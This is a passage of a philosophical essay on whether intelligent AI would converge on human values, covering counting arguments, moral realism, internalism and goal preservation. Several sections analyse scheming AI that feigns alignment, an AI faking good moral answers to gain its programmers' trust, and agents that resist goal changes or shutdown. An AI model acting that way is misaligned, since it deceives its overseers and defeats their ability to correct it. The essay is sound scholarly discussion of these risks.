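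Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that moral systems agree about ordinary cases because people built them to fit those cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules all oppose stealing from the poor. Alexander suggests that if each group carried its system to the limit, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the religious believers would have us sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even small differences within one system might matter. Classical utilitarians could split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and each faction would regard the others' universes as a waste.

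One possible answer is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. A mind's *extrapolated volition* is what it would want if it knew more and had reflected longer, and perhaps most humans have much the same one. Carlsmith calls this a "convenient" empirical hypothesis that nobody has defended properly. Yudkowsky has argued that an AI's false beliefs get corrected because they produce wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects its utility function, so an AI that reflected on its goals to make them consistent could end up with almost any goals. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to people, who also have messy and conflicting motives. Many of those motives are also selfish or partial. If Bob and Sally each want the same things for themselves, they could reflect for centuries without agreeing about who should have them.

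Taken to its conclusion, the argument that value is fragile implies that none of us should trust anyone else with great power, or even ourselves next week, since reading a book might change our values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans, if put in charge, would create a much better world than one full of paperclips, and he treats this as a clue. If the differences between humans are not ruinous, then value is less fragile than the general argument implies, and some artificial minds might also differ from us without ruinous results. They could not differ too much, though, because a universe of paperclips contains nothing that any human tradition values, whereas a classical utilitarian's universe at least contains happiness.

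### Small by what measure?

There are infinitely many possible goals, and no probability distribution can give every member of an infinite list the same chance. So anyone who says that human values occupy a tiny part of the space of goals must first decide how much weight each goal gets. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose you draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a straight line across the circle at random. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how you choose the line, even if you treat all the options equally. If you choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, the chance is one third. If you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the chance is one half. If you choose a random point inside the circle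 as the line's midpoint, the chance is one quarter.

A popular choice of weights for goals is a simplicity prior, which halves a goal's weight for every extra bit in its shortest description. AIXI's mixture weights environments in the same way. Suppose that a program of 200 bits can score outcomes by paperclips and that one of 1,200 bits is needed to score them by human values. Both figures are invented, and only the difference between them matters:

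weight of paperclips ÷ weight of human values = 2^(−200) ÷ 2^(−1,200) = 2^1,000

That ratio, 2 to the power of 1,000, is roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. The result hardly changes if human values are a region and not a single point. Suppose a million slightly different goals, each of 1,200 bits, would serve us about equally well. Adding their weights together divides the ratio by a million, or about 2 to the power of 20, which still leaves about 2 to the power of 980. This kind of reasoning underlies the statement in the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* that a random artificial general intelligence is highly unlikely to maximise human values.

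The length of a description depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which one short instruction meant "human values", and a simplicity prior based on it would favour those values. A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* answers that this just hides the information in the prior, and that friendly goals take up a very small share of possible goals on almost any measure not designed to favour them. The post's author replies that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and gives an example from biology. Among all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few produce legs, and most of the rest would presumably produce blobs of brain. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals, because natural selection does not draw DNA sequences at random. The author accepts that a counting argument gives some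 evidence, but thinks it should count for less the further it is from how people actually make AI systems.

I would give the commenter's point more weight if the question were about minds in general, but hardly anyone builds a mind at random.

 

### A short pointer to human values

An agent that has learned a great deal about the world can use the concepts in its world model as something like a programming language, and a goal written in those concepts can be much shorter than one that starts from nothing. Suppose the model has about a million concepts, so that picking one out takes 20 bits. "Paperclip" then takes 20 bits instead of 200. "These human minds" also takes 20, and if defining "what they would endorse on reflection" takes another 80, the whole goal takes 100 bits instead of 1,200. The difference between the two goals shrinks from 1,000 bits to 80, and the factor favoring paperclips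 falls from about 10^301 to about 10^24. People often talk about what they would want if they thought longer, so the model may already have a concept for that too. The human goal would then take 40 bits, and the factor would be only about a million.

An indirect goal is simpler because it refers to the minds that contain values such as friendship and freedom, and leaves the agent to work out the details. Arbital claims that no simple goal states human values directly, but explicitly makes an exception for such "meta" solutions. It also warns that nobody knows a simple rule for getting from observations of humans to their true values. A slightly wrong reference might pick out what people say they would endorse, or what somebody could talk them into endorsing.

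A paperclip maximiser with a good model of people could work out what a short pointer to human values refers to, but what it learned would only improve its predictions and not change its utility function. Being able to describe a goal briefly is no reason to adopt it. For example, "Maximise the number of red doors in Paris" is short and clear, but no reader will feel inclined to follow it.

A short pointer to human values helps a designer who wants to give an agent those values, and it makes a learning process that favors short descriptions more likely to find them. It doesn't change an agent that already has a different goal. Arbital even advises suspicion of an AI that gives surprisingly good moral answers, since the AI may have learned only that such answers make its programmers trust it.

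### Whether training resembles a random draw

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) make the most forceful attack on counting arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They target an argument about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it pursues its own. The argument is that almost any goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas only a few specific goals would make it honestly well behaved, so training should produce a schemer, other things being equal.

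Belrose and Pope answer the counting argument with a parody. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 example problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Practically all of these functions give the wrong answer to most other problems. The network learned to add, although by the logic of counting it should have memorised its examples and failed at everything else.

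Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others, and found many such networks close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. In one comparison, the bad networks scored below 53 per cent on new examples, where guessing would score 50, while the ordinary network scored 98.5. Training evidently does not select at random among the networks that fit the data.

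Belrose and Pope object to reasoning from the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. The principle works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely. Applied carelessly, it gives any event a 50 per cent chance, since the event either happens or doesn't. They also object to the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" that could hold anything. They think a trained network learns many habits of behaviour, and that a "goal" is our summary of those habits. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent.

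Several replies accept the addition example but deny that it refutes the counting argument. Far more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple function than a complicated one. If we count settings instead of functions, we should expect the network to learn to add, because addition is simple and a list of arbitrary errors is not. Counting settings is then equivalent to favoring simplicity. One commenter also argues that a capable AI could have any goal and still do well in training, since giving the right answers would be its best strategy for reaching that goal later. We could then infer little about its goal from its good performance.

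Another commenter finds this too strong because it seems to rule out much that trained systems already do well. He cites an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), in which an AI was trained on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right instead of to collect the coin. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to go for the coin, even though there are vastly more bizarre rules that would also have fit the moved coins.

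The parody succeeds against arguments that weight all goals equally, but the replies show that a better-weighted argument survives it. Such an argument needs facts about which goals training favours, and once we have those facts, counting goals adds little. A rare outcome need not be hard to reach if some process selects for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Convergence and Compromise* that very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common. Gyges makes the same objection in *Counting Arguments and AI*, comparing these arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them.

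None of this supports the view that intelligence alone produces morality. Belrose and Pope expect trained systems to behave well because their training data illustrate good behaviour. By the same reasoning, a system trained with equal care on examples of ruthless paperclip production should learn that behaviour instead.

### The convergent morality thesis

The size of the region would matter much less if many different minds moved towards it when they reflected. Owen Cotton-Barratt defends this possibility in *Moral ~realism*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His *convergent morality thesis* is that a "non-tiny fraction" of possible minds have roughly the same extrapolated volition, and that it matches what we would end up thinking good. He gives this a probability of about 75 per cent, up from 60 in a draft two years earlier, and calls the figure "non-robust". If he is right,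 human values are not complex, because a short phrase such as "what evolved social minds conclude by moral reflection" would be enough to specify them, though working out what they are from that phrase might take an enormous amount of computation.

His evidence comes mostly from people. When we reflect, we often reach moral views that we could have defended to our former selves. He would sooner move towards the opinion of someone clever who had thought about a question for a long time than the other way round. If he had to give someone control of the universe, he would care more about whether they would make a serious effort to work out what is right than about their present opinions. He finds these intuitions stronger in ethics than in matters of taste, and stronger for people from similar cultures than for people from distant ones.

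The obvious difficulty is that morality may be partly derivable and partly not. Cotton-Barratt imagines one society that values paperclips above all and another that feels the same about staples. Both might well work out that they should forbid theft and put resources where they do most good, since a society with such rules produces more stationery. This part of morality is derivable from almost any starting point. But no amount of reflection on property would turn the staple-lovers towards paperclips. Human morality may likewise have begun as a set of rules that helped societies to produce more humans, but he thinks our reflection has already gone beyond that purpose. He sees three places where it could end up:

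| Where reflection leads | His probability | What it would mean for minds unlike ours |
|---|---|---|
| Each human ends up with significantly different values | 40% | No common human target for them to reach |
| Many humans agree, because of peculiarities of our species | 15% | No reason to expect them to agree with us |
| Human morality converges on something more universal | 45% | Some alien minds would agree, perhaps only those that evolved in societies |

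He considers the middle outcome the least likely because it would require the similarity among human minds to be special. That seems too harsh. Humans share genes, a brain structure and a long history of talking to each other, so similar minds could plausibly reach similar conclusions while very different ones did not. He doesn't explain how the 45 per cent he gives the third outcome fits with his overall figure of 75 per cent. But he thinks we should heavily discount the first outcome when making decisions, and leaving it out altogether gives the third 45 chances in 60, or 75 per cent. He also mentions that agreement could arise less directly, through bargains between distant agents that never meet.

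Commenters on the post dispute several of these steps. One says that agents bargain when they have *not* converged. Another grants that humans share some moral assumptions and methods of argument, but doubts that they share enough for full agreement, and suggests that the overlap may come partly from conformity, in which case we shouldn't expect to agree with societies we have never met. A third objects to discounting the outcome in which humans diverge, because even then a person's eventual values would probably resemble their present ones more than a stranger's would, and people could still get much of what they wanted through trade. More favourably, one commenter notes that evolution has often produced the same solution twice, as with the eyes of humans and octopuses. But humans and octopuses both needed to see, and a paperclip maximiser may have no comparable need for morality.

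According to Richard Ngo's *Science-informed normativity* (2022), we have to restate our values in new concepts as we learn more. Small details in how we restate them might make nearly identical values diverge, and very different values might converge if they turn out to concern different aspects of the same thing. Nobody has observed this process in minds very different from ours, so the evidence from human reflection covers only a small part of the range of possible minds. Even among humans, Moorhouse and MacAskill think it unlikely that most people will both identify what is good and be moved to pursue it, because much present moral agreement is instrumental and past moral progress may have been partly luck.

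Cotton-Barratt's thesis applies only to a "non-tiny fraction" of all possible minds, which leaves plenty of room for exceptions such as the paperclip maximiser. The problem of measures also arises again, because the fraction means nothing until somebody weights the minds. His most promising candidates for agreement are minds that evolved among others of their kind and habitually reflect on morality. A paperclip maximiser that kept its scoring rule would still want paperclips after any amount of reflection. One commenter, who has written a series of posts against moral realism, considers a version of realism on which the true morality is whatever people would agree on under ideal conditions if they wanted to do the most altruistic thing. He thinks even this version is almost certainly false in its strongest form, and it applies only to people who already want to be altruistic.

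## Could moral truths move any sufficiently intelligent agent?

If there are moral truths, very different minds might come to agree about morality for the same reason that they would agree about the mass of the moon, because each would be studying the same thing. A paperclip maximiser could study it too, and on some views of morality it could not learn the answer and go on caring only about paperclips. The argument for this has four premises:

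1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks.
2. An agent that reasons well enough can find out which ones.
3. A superintelligence reasons well enough, so it would know them.
4. Anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right has some motivation to do it.

It seems to follow that a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examined moral realism as one of several possible weaknesses in the standard theory of what an advanced AI would want, and found none conclusive. Dung credits Häggström with this argument and restates it to answer it.

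Premise 1 is moral realism. Premise 2 is the denial of moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths. Premise 4 is moral internalism, and philosophers who reject it call themselves externalists. In his 2021 paper, Häggström calls the full set of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He remarks on how benign the universe would be if they were all true, since the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently clever arrangement of matter strives for the good.

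Häggström doubts that we live in such a universe, but he admits that his case against it is partly circular. His reply to Lindenfors assumed that a superintelligence can have paperclips as a stable final goal, which anyone who accepts the four premises denies.

The premises are respectable. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, in which 65 per cent of metaethicists, who study what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism, while 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. Internalism drew 41 per cent and externalism 45 per cent. The survey did not ask about moral scepticism, which Dung says plays only a minor role in current debates.

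But the argument works only if realism and internalism are both true. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent of metaethicists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung cautions that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably lower, and could be as low as 7 per cent if the same people answered both questions. The two views are also in tension. If the wrongness of killing is a fact like the mass of the moon, it is easy to imagine somebody knowing it and not caring. Moral judgements would motivate by their nature if calling an act wrong were more like expressing disapproval of it, but then there may be no independent fact for a superintelligence to discover.

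### A version with probabilities

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes realism and argues that a superintelligence is likely to be moral. It argues that greater intelligence tends to cause truer beliefs, including moral ones, and that believing an act wrong is a good reason and motivator for not doing it. The argument doesn't need these premises to hold without exception. The post grants that a paperclip maximiser could still exist somewhere among possible minds, but disputes Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's goals.

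One commenter objects that each step describes only a tendency, and that several weak tendencies together do not make the conclusion "likely". A simple example supports this objection. Suppose intelligence correlates at 0.5 with true moral beliefs, those beliefs correlate at 0.5 with moral motives, and those motives correlate at 0.5 with moral final goals. In a simple chain with no other links, the correlation between intelligence and moral final goals is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. That would be a real effect, but too weak to predict much about any single agent.

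Another commenter looked for the effect in people, using a statistical model of survey answers to check whether scores on the ACT, an American college entrance test, correlate with statements about doing good. He found no meaningful positive correlation. This is poor evidence because people's descriptions of their own virtue may not reflect how virtuous they are, a point raised in a further exchange. Findings about American test-takers would also be weak evidence about a superintelligence.

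### Moral knowledge and mathematical knowledge

A maximiser that takes over the world will have to know calculus. It will also know that there is no largest prime number and that no bachelor is married, facts it must reach by reasoning rather than observation. Moral realists can fairly ask why an agent that reasons this well would not also discover moral facts, if those too are truths that nobody can observe.

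Those who think moral truths would move any sufficiently intelligent agent can add that imagining an exception proves little. We can imagine a being that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, which it denies, and a few clever people come close to this. But nobody would expect a machine that reasoned far better than us in general to deny evolution. Similarly, Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays may be easy to describe, but a mind that thought clearly enough about pain would presumably notice that the day of the week makes no difference to how much it hurts.

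Other realists doubt that reasoning works like this in ethics. A false belief in mathematics usually leads to a contradiction that a good reasoner will eventually catch, but the view that only paperclips matter doesn't seem to contradict itself. If many complete moral outlooks are each consistent, an agent that improves its beliefs only by making them more coherent will settle into one near its starting point, with no way to find out if that outlook is false. The optimistic realist has to hold that an agent can also grasp directly, through reasoning, that happiness is worth more than paperclips. That may be possible, but able philosophers have disagreed about such matters for a very long time, so if this ability exists, human intelligence doesn't make it reliable.

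*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, is more sympathetic to premise 3. Danaher thinks that part of what it means for an agent to be more intelligent is that its beliefs are more accurate. He says Bostrom avoids the issue by defining intelligence as skill in prediction and planning, which he calls a "dubious definitional game". In a later piece, quoted in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 9*, he concedes that if intelligence is the ability to get what one wants, an agent may not need true beliefs about everything. He compares this to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection keeps whatever helps genes to survive, and that a false belief may sometimes help as much as a true one. Danaher notes that many reject Plantinga's argument, and that the people who build AI systems would presumably want them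 to believe truths. But Bostrom needs to claim only that great intelligence might come without true beliefs in some particular domain.

### Universally compelling arguments

Yudkowsky has a more general reason to doubt that any moral argument could persuade every intelligent mind. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he treats a mind as a physical system. When the system accepts an argument, its state changes, and it should be possible to build a second system that changes differently in response to the same argument.

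Yudkowsky concludes that no argument is compelling in itself, and that whether a mind accepts an argument depends on how that mind works. He imagines a machine that signals agreement when a certain transistor outputs +3 volts. A second machine is identical except that, at the critical moment, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and resets the output to −3 volts. This breaks no law of physics, because the builders put him there. For an argument to convince all possible minds, a little blue woman whom nobody had built in would have to appear from nowhere and stop him.

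Yudkowsky argues that the program is the whole of the AI, so there is no reasonable person behind it who could treat the paperclip goal as a suggestion and choose a better one. If the AI reviews its own goals, it does so because part of the program makes it, and it uses whatever standard that part contains. When a commenter proposed telling an AI what various humans think is right and letting it work out who is correct, Yudkowsky asked what code would make that judgement and where the code would come from. The commenter replied that if we could already write out the answer, the AI would not be smarter than us. That is a fair reply about the details, but it doesn't explain what would make the unknown code favour kindness over paperclips.

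The grey man is as much a problem for geometry as for morality, because he could sit just as well under the transistor that signals agreement with a geometric proof. In Lewis Carroll's fable of Achilles and the tortoise, the tortoise accepts a statement A and accepts that if A is true then B is true, but declines to accept B. Achilles gets it to grant an extra premise, that anyone who accepts the first two must accept B. The tortoise still declines, so Achilles needs another premise, and then another. No list of premises will make a mind draw a conclusion unless that mind already has the habit of drawing conclusions.

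Scientific conclusions also depend on an agent's starting assumptions. Yudkowsky describes two observers who see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. One uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds 1 to the number of reds and 2 to the number of draws, so the chance that the next ball is red is (4 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 5/7. The other starts from a different belief about the barrel and arrives at 2/7. Both follow the laws of probability correctly. An observer who always expected patterns to reverse could even take a long record of failed predictions as a sign that its next prediction would succeed.

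The existence of minds that would reject every moral argument doesn't refute moral realism. Some minds would also reject arithmetic or the evidence for the age of the earth, yet hardly anyone concludes that these are matters of taste. Yudkowsky's position is consistent with this. He says that notions of validity, worth and even objectivity cannot rest on persuading all physically possible minds, which is different from saying that there is no validity, worth or objectivity.

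But most people who hope that a superintelligence will see moral reason have in mind only minds that work, not rocks, tortoises or machines with grey men in them. A creature that wants to live but concludes that it should drink something it knows is poisonous will soon die, so the claim need not cover it. This restriction is reasonable unless a working mind is defined as one that agrees with us, which would make the claim trivially true. A better test is whether a mind's beliefs and habits of inference help it get what it wants. Arithmetic clearly helps with almost any goal, and morality would have to do the same to compel the same minds.

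### The price of ignoring arithmetic

Suppose a paperclip maximiser can buy wire from one of two suppliers. The first offers 30 coils, each enough for 400 paperclips, and the second offers 20 coils, each enough for 700. The second supplier uses forced labour.

| What the maximiser does | Supplier it picks | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies correctly and ignores the forced labour | Second | 14,000 |
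| Rejects multiplication and goes by the number of coils | First | 12,000 |
| Multiplies correctly and refuses to profit from forced labour | First | 12,000 |

Rejecting arithmetic costs the maximiser 2,000 paperclips, a loss by the only measure it has. If it could inspect its own workings it would want to repair the fault, and so would an engineer who wanted paperclips. Ignoring the forced labour costs it nothing by that measure, and it would lose 2,000 paperclips by starting to care. (Other people might punish it for the purchase, which would give it a reason to behave, but a reason of a different kind.)

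How much damage a blind spot does therefore depends on the goal. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, another LessWrong post, makes this point about Parfit's man. If he wants to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, his indifference to future Tuesdays will ruin his plans, because he will keep accepting agony on Tuesday to avoid a small pain on Wednesday. If he wanted only to collect stamps, he could have the same indifference and lose few stamps.

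The parallel with mathematics still partly holds. Some mathematics is so remote from any application that a maximiser could ignore it forever without hindering its objective, and we don't think it any less true. A moral realist can say the same of ethics, and add that an agent that ignores a moral truth is mistaken even if this never hinders its objective. That may be right, but the agent would have no reason to look for such a mistake, so a realist who defends moral truth this way gives up the prediction that intelligent agents will act on it.

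A second limit of the analogy is that, even if moral truths are as discoverable as mathematical ones, it only helps support the claim that a superintelligence would know them, not the claim that it would care about them. A person can know mathematics perfectly well without wanting anything in particular. For example, people who learn that there are infinitely many primes don't feel bound to do anything about it.

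### What internalism says about an unmoved expert

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. They ask why, if it can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances, it couldn't also work out that doing so has negative utility. Häggström answers that it depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer games won, the claim is false, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe it. If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more pain in the world, the claim may be true and the AI may well believe it, but the AI can still reply that it only cares about winning at Go.

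Moral internalism is meant to rule out that reply. On the strong version that Dung considers, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has a motivation or a reason to do it. Only the version about motivation would affect what a machine does, and an agent can have a motivation without acting on it. Suppose the belief that killing is wrong lowers the maximiser's score for a plan by 1,000 points per death, and a plan would make 50,000 extra paperclips and kill 40 people. The plan still comes out 10,000 points ahead, so the maximiser carries it out despite having some motivation not to.

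Danaher thinks Bostrom's objection that strong desires could outweigh motivating beliefs underrates morality. He argues that a moral belief is partly defined by giving a decisive reason, so if moral beliefs motivate at all, they should motivate strongly. He also thinks Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might have nothing like beliefs or desires only restates the orthogonality thesis it is meant to defend. One member of the reading group was not fully persuaded by the objection about strong desires either, but for the opposite reason. He argued that if other desires can always outweigh the motivating beliefs, then Hume's view that beliefs don't motivate is near enough to true, and Bostrom might as well have relied on it.

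Many internalists hold a weaker view, conditional internalism, which says that a moral judgement motivates a person if they are psychologically normal, practically rational, or meet some other condition. A paperclip maximiser would not be psychologically normal, and much of the dispute is about whether it must be practically rational in the required sense. Dung sets these weaker views aside and grants his opponents the strongest form of internalism, because he thinks the argument fails even then.

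His reason concerns amoralists, people who understand morality very well and don't care about it. Imagine a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers, gives her friends wise moral advice, and has never felt any motivation to follow it herself. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say her statements are not sincere moral judgements. Perhaps she uses "ought" as if in inverted commas, to report what others call obligatory, or perhaps she lacks full competence with the word. Either way, they disqualify her statements because she lacks the motivation. Her intelligence may have no defect, and more of it would not motivate her.

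Internalism, then, is a claim about which states of mind count as moral judgements. It doesn't predict that learning ethics will change anyone's behaviour. All bachelors are necessarily unmarried, but a bachelor can still marry, and we then stop calling him a bachelor. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the strong internalist can conclude that it wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

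The four premises therefore depend on two meanings of "know". A superintelligence could very probably know the moral truths as the professor does, by being able to give every argument and answer, but knowing them in that sense need not motivate it. If knowing them instead requires a sincere judgement of the kind that always motivates, then premise 3 assumes that intelligence brings the motivation, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. A commenter on the LessWrong post about realism argues that believing there is an objectively privileged system in which an act is wrong is far from believing that the act is wrong, and that even this is far from not doing it.

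An internalist could respond that the professor is missing a part of moral reality that only sincere judgement reveals, and that a mind with this gap shouldn't be called superintelligent. This response is consistent, but it doesn't reduce the danger, because a machine with the gap could still plan better than everyone else.

### The missing faculty

Bostrom suggests that an agent might have excellent instrumental reasoning but lack some faculty needed to fully comprehend the moral facts. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues that this concedes more than he seems to notice. If such facts exist and motivate whoever comprehends them, the question becomes which goals an agent can pursue well without comprehending them. An agent trying to turn everyone into paperclips would meet considerable human resistance, so it would have to predict what humans will do. Human behaviour depends in part on morality.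 The post argues that to predict it well in unfamiliar situations, the agent would have to understand the moral truths behind it, and would then be compelled to obey them. Very intelligent agents could still have harmless goals without any moral comprehension, but a large and alarming part of Bostrom's graph would be empty.

The post acknowledges weak points in its argument and warns that motivated reasoning will follow. Moral facts might not exist, or might not motivate agents. An implicit grasp of them that is enough to predict people might not motivate agents either. Some agents might not need to predict people at all, because their goals are too small for anyone to notice, their effects are too remote for anyone to stop in time, or the agents are already so powerful that nothing people do could matter.

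The most doubtful step is from predicting people to grasping moral truth. People act on what they *believe* to be right, and an agent can predict what they will do without sharing their beliefs. An atheist, for example, can predict who will fast during Ramadan without believing that God requires it. Suppose the maximiser knows that 80 per cent of its workers think unpaid overtime is unfair, and that 60 per cent of those who think so will strike. It can expect 48 per cent to strike without deciding whether unpaid overtime is unfair.

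New situations are harder, because people reason to new moral conclusions, and a good predictor may have to follow their reasoning. But it has to follow bad reasoning as well as good, so where people's conclusions depart from the moral truth, the best predictor will reproduce their mistakes. Even if it fully modeled someone's excellent moral reasoning, it would be in the position of Dung's amoralist, who can produce such reasoning on demand. A confidence trickster does this to a limited extent, since he has to know exactly what his victims feel they owe a friend in trouble.

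### If the moral truth did move it

Suppose a superintelligence would, after all, both discover the moral truth and act on it. Most people who find this reassuring assume that the truth resembles what they already believe. Danaher suggests it could be nihilism, the view that nothing is worth pursuing more than anything else. Greater intelligence would then rule out no goals, or at least none below the ultimate ones, and he says that "all bets are off". A commenter on the LessWrong post about realism similarly argues that if our present moral beliefs are wrong, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us.

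Even a less exotic moral theory would be bad for humans if it moved a superintelligence to act. Häggström considers a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that one ought to bring about as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are very far from the best arrangement, so it would use ours as raw material. If hedonistic utilitarianism were true but did not move machines by itself, the designers would have to choose between what was best for humanity and what was best for the universe. Bostrom proposes a compromise that would leave us the Milky Way and turn the other hundred billion galaxies into hedonium.

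Häggström deals with the uncertainty by giving the Tall Order a probability strictly between zero and one. Danaher, who is inclined to accept some version of the argument from motivating beliefs, recommends proceeding for now as if the orthogonality thesis were true. The two recommendations are compatible. Suppose someone estimates the danger on the assumption that the Tall Order is false, but gives it a 20 per cent chance of being true. They should lower their estimate by a fifth at most, and by less if it is possible that the moral truth does not give humans special importance.

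## Would a capable agent question its own goal?

Even if no moral truth can motivate a paperclip maximiser, it might become moral by thinking about what it is doing. A capable planner can examine its beliefs, methods and plans, so it can presumably also examine the goal those plans serve. The outcome would then depend on the standard it used to judge that goal.

Suppose the maximiser considers rewriting its utility function so that it cares about human welfare and nothing else. If it keeps its present goal, it expects to make a million paperclips. If it adopts the moral goal, it expects to make a thousand, because people need a few for their offices. The rewriting is an action like any other, and the agent scores it with the utility function it has when it makes the choice:

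EU(keep the paperclip goal) = 1,000,000

EU(adopt the moral goal) = 1,000

So the agent keeps its paperclip goal, because it judges the change only by how many paperclips would result. If it switched to the goal of helping people, it might later strongly approve of the switch, since helping people scores highly under the new utility function, but that future approval doesn't count for the present agent. This tendency to keep one's present final goal is called *goal preservation*. It is an instrumental goal for almost any agent, because an agent that keeps pursuing something usually ends up with more of it.

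An agent with good goals would keep them for the same reason that the maximiser refuses to become kind. Arbital describes offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects that taking it would lead to more murders and he judges that prospect by his current values. Telling him that he would be happy with his new values afterwards wouldn't change his mind.

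Greater intelligence would help the maximiser estimate the two scores more accurately. It would change the decision only if the first estimates were badly wrong in a way that favoured the moral goal. The agent does need some foresight, as in the theorem on self-modification by Everitt, Filan and colleagues. Gandhi might swallow the pill if he thought it was aspirin, and a maximiser that misunderstood its own code might damage its goal by accident. But such an accident is not moral reflection, and there is no reason to expect it to produce a moral goal.

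### Whether dropping a goal is a mistake

Rationality may not require an agent to preserve its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can abandon its goal without being instrumentally irrational. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. She turned down no cake while she had the goal, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had. They don't predict that AI systems will abandon their goals.

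A critic in the online discussion of the paper replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. If she decides not to press it, she makes a mistake on the first day, because she still wants the wall blue and knows it will stay unpainted.

The critic seems right about Marian, because her goal concerns the wall and not her state of mind on the second day. Ronya's case is more persuasive, because it is natural to read her goal as applying only while she has it. A paperclip maximiser resembles Marian, since its utility function scores the paperclips that exist in the future, whatever the maximiser wants by then. Southan grants in the discussion that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to keep their goals. If the paper is right, it shows only that the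 maximiser can drop its goal without error, which gives it no reason to adopt a moral one.

### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

This derivation assumes an agent that judges everything by its goal but never questions the goal itself. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that such an agent could have the kind of intelligence that would make it dangerous. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk, the risk of human extinction, from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

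To escape our control, an AI would need more of the *general intelligence* that people have. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find means to a given goal. If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both claims, the orthogonality thesis looks false, because general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about this and decide to live differently. If it means instrumental intelligence, the agent can keep its fixed goal, but it is unclear how it would become a threat. Programs already play Go far better than any human without being able to do anything outside the game.

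A Go program could threaten people only if it could reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon think this ability to consider a wider context is what makes intelligence general, and that it also lets an adult playing chess with a small child see that crushing the child is not the point. They ask why the program would consider robbing a bank to pay for the bribe but not consider whether winning matters, and they write that the line "seems to be arbitrary."

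Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The comparison doesn't quite support their conclusion. A general who retreats in order to win the war has changed her plans but kept her final goal, as a paperclip maximiser might close a factory in order to build a better one. To do what they have in mind, she would have to ask whether her side ought to win. Generals sometimes do ask this, but they also care about things other than victory. An adult who lets a child win a game likewise wants the child to enjoy it, and a machine whose only goal is to win has no such wish.

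### Häggström's case-by-case reply

Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal, and reject them all because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Häggström takes the four in turn:

| Why the agent might keep a bad goal | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It cannot reflect on its goals | Impossible for a superintelligence, which by definition can do whatever thinking humans can |
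| It can reflect but doesn't | Uncertain; it would probably reflect sometimes, depending on its design |
| It reflects but does not revise | Usually what would happen, because of goal preservation |
| It revises but does not act on the new goal | Impossible, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

So his view depends mainly on the third row. The agent can ask whether another goal would be better, but it will judge each goal by how many paperclips would result.

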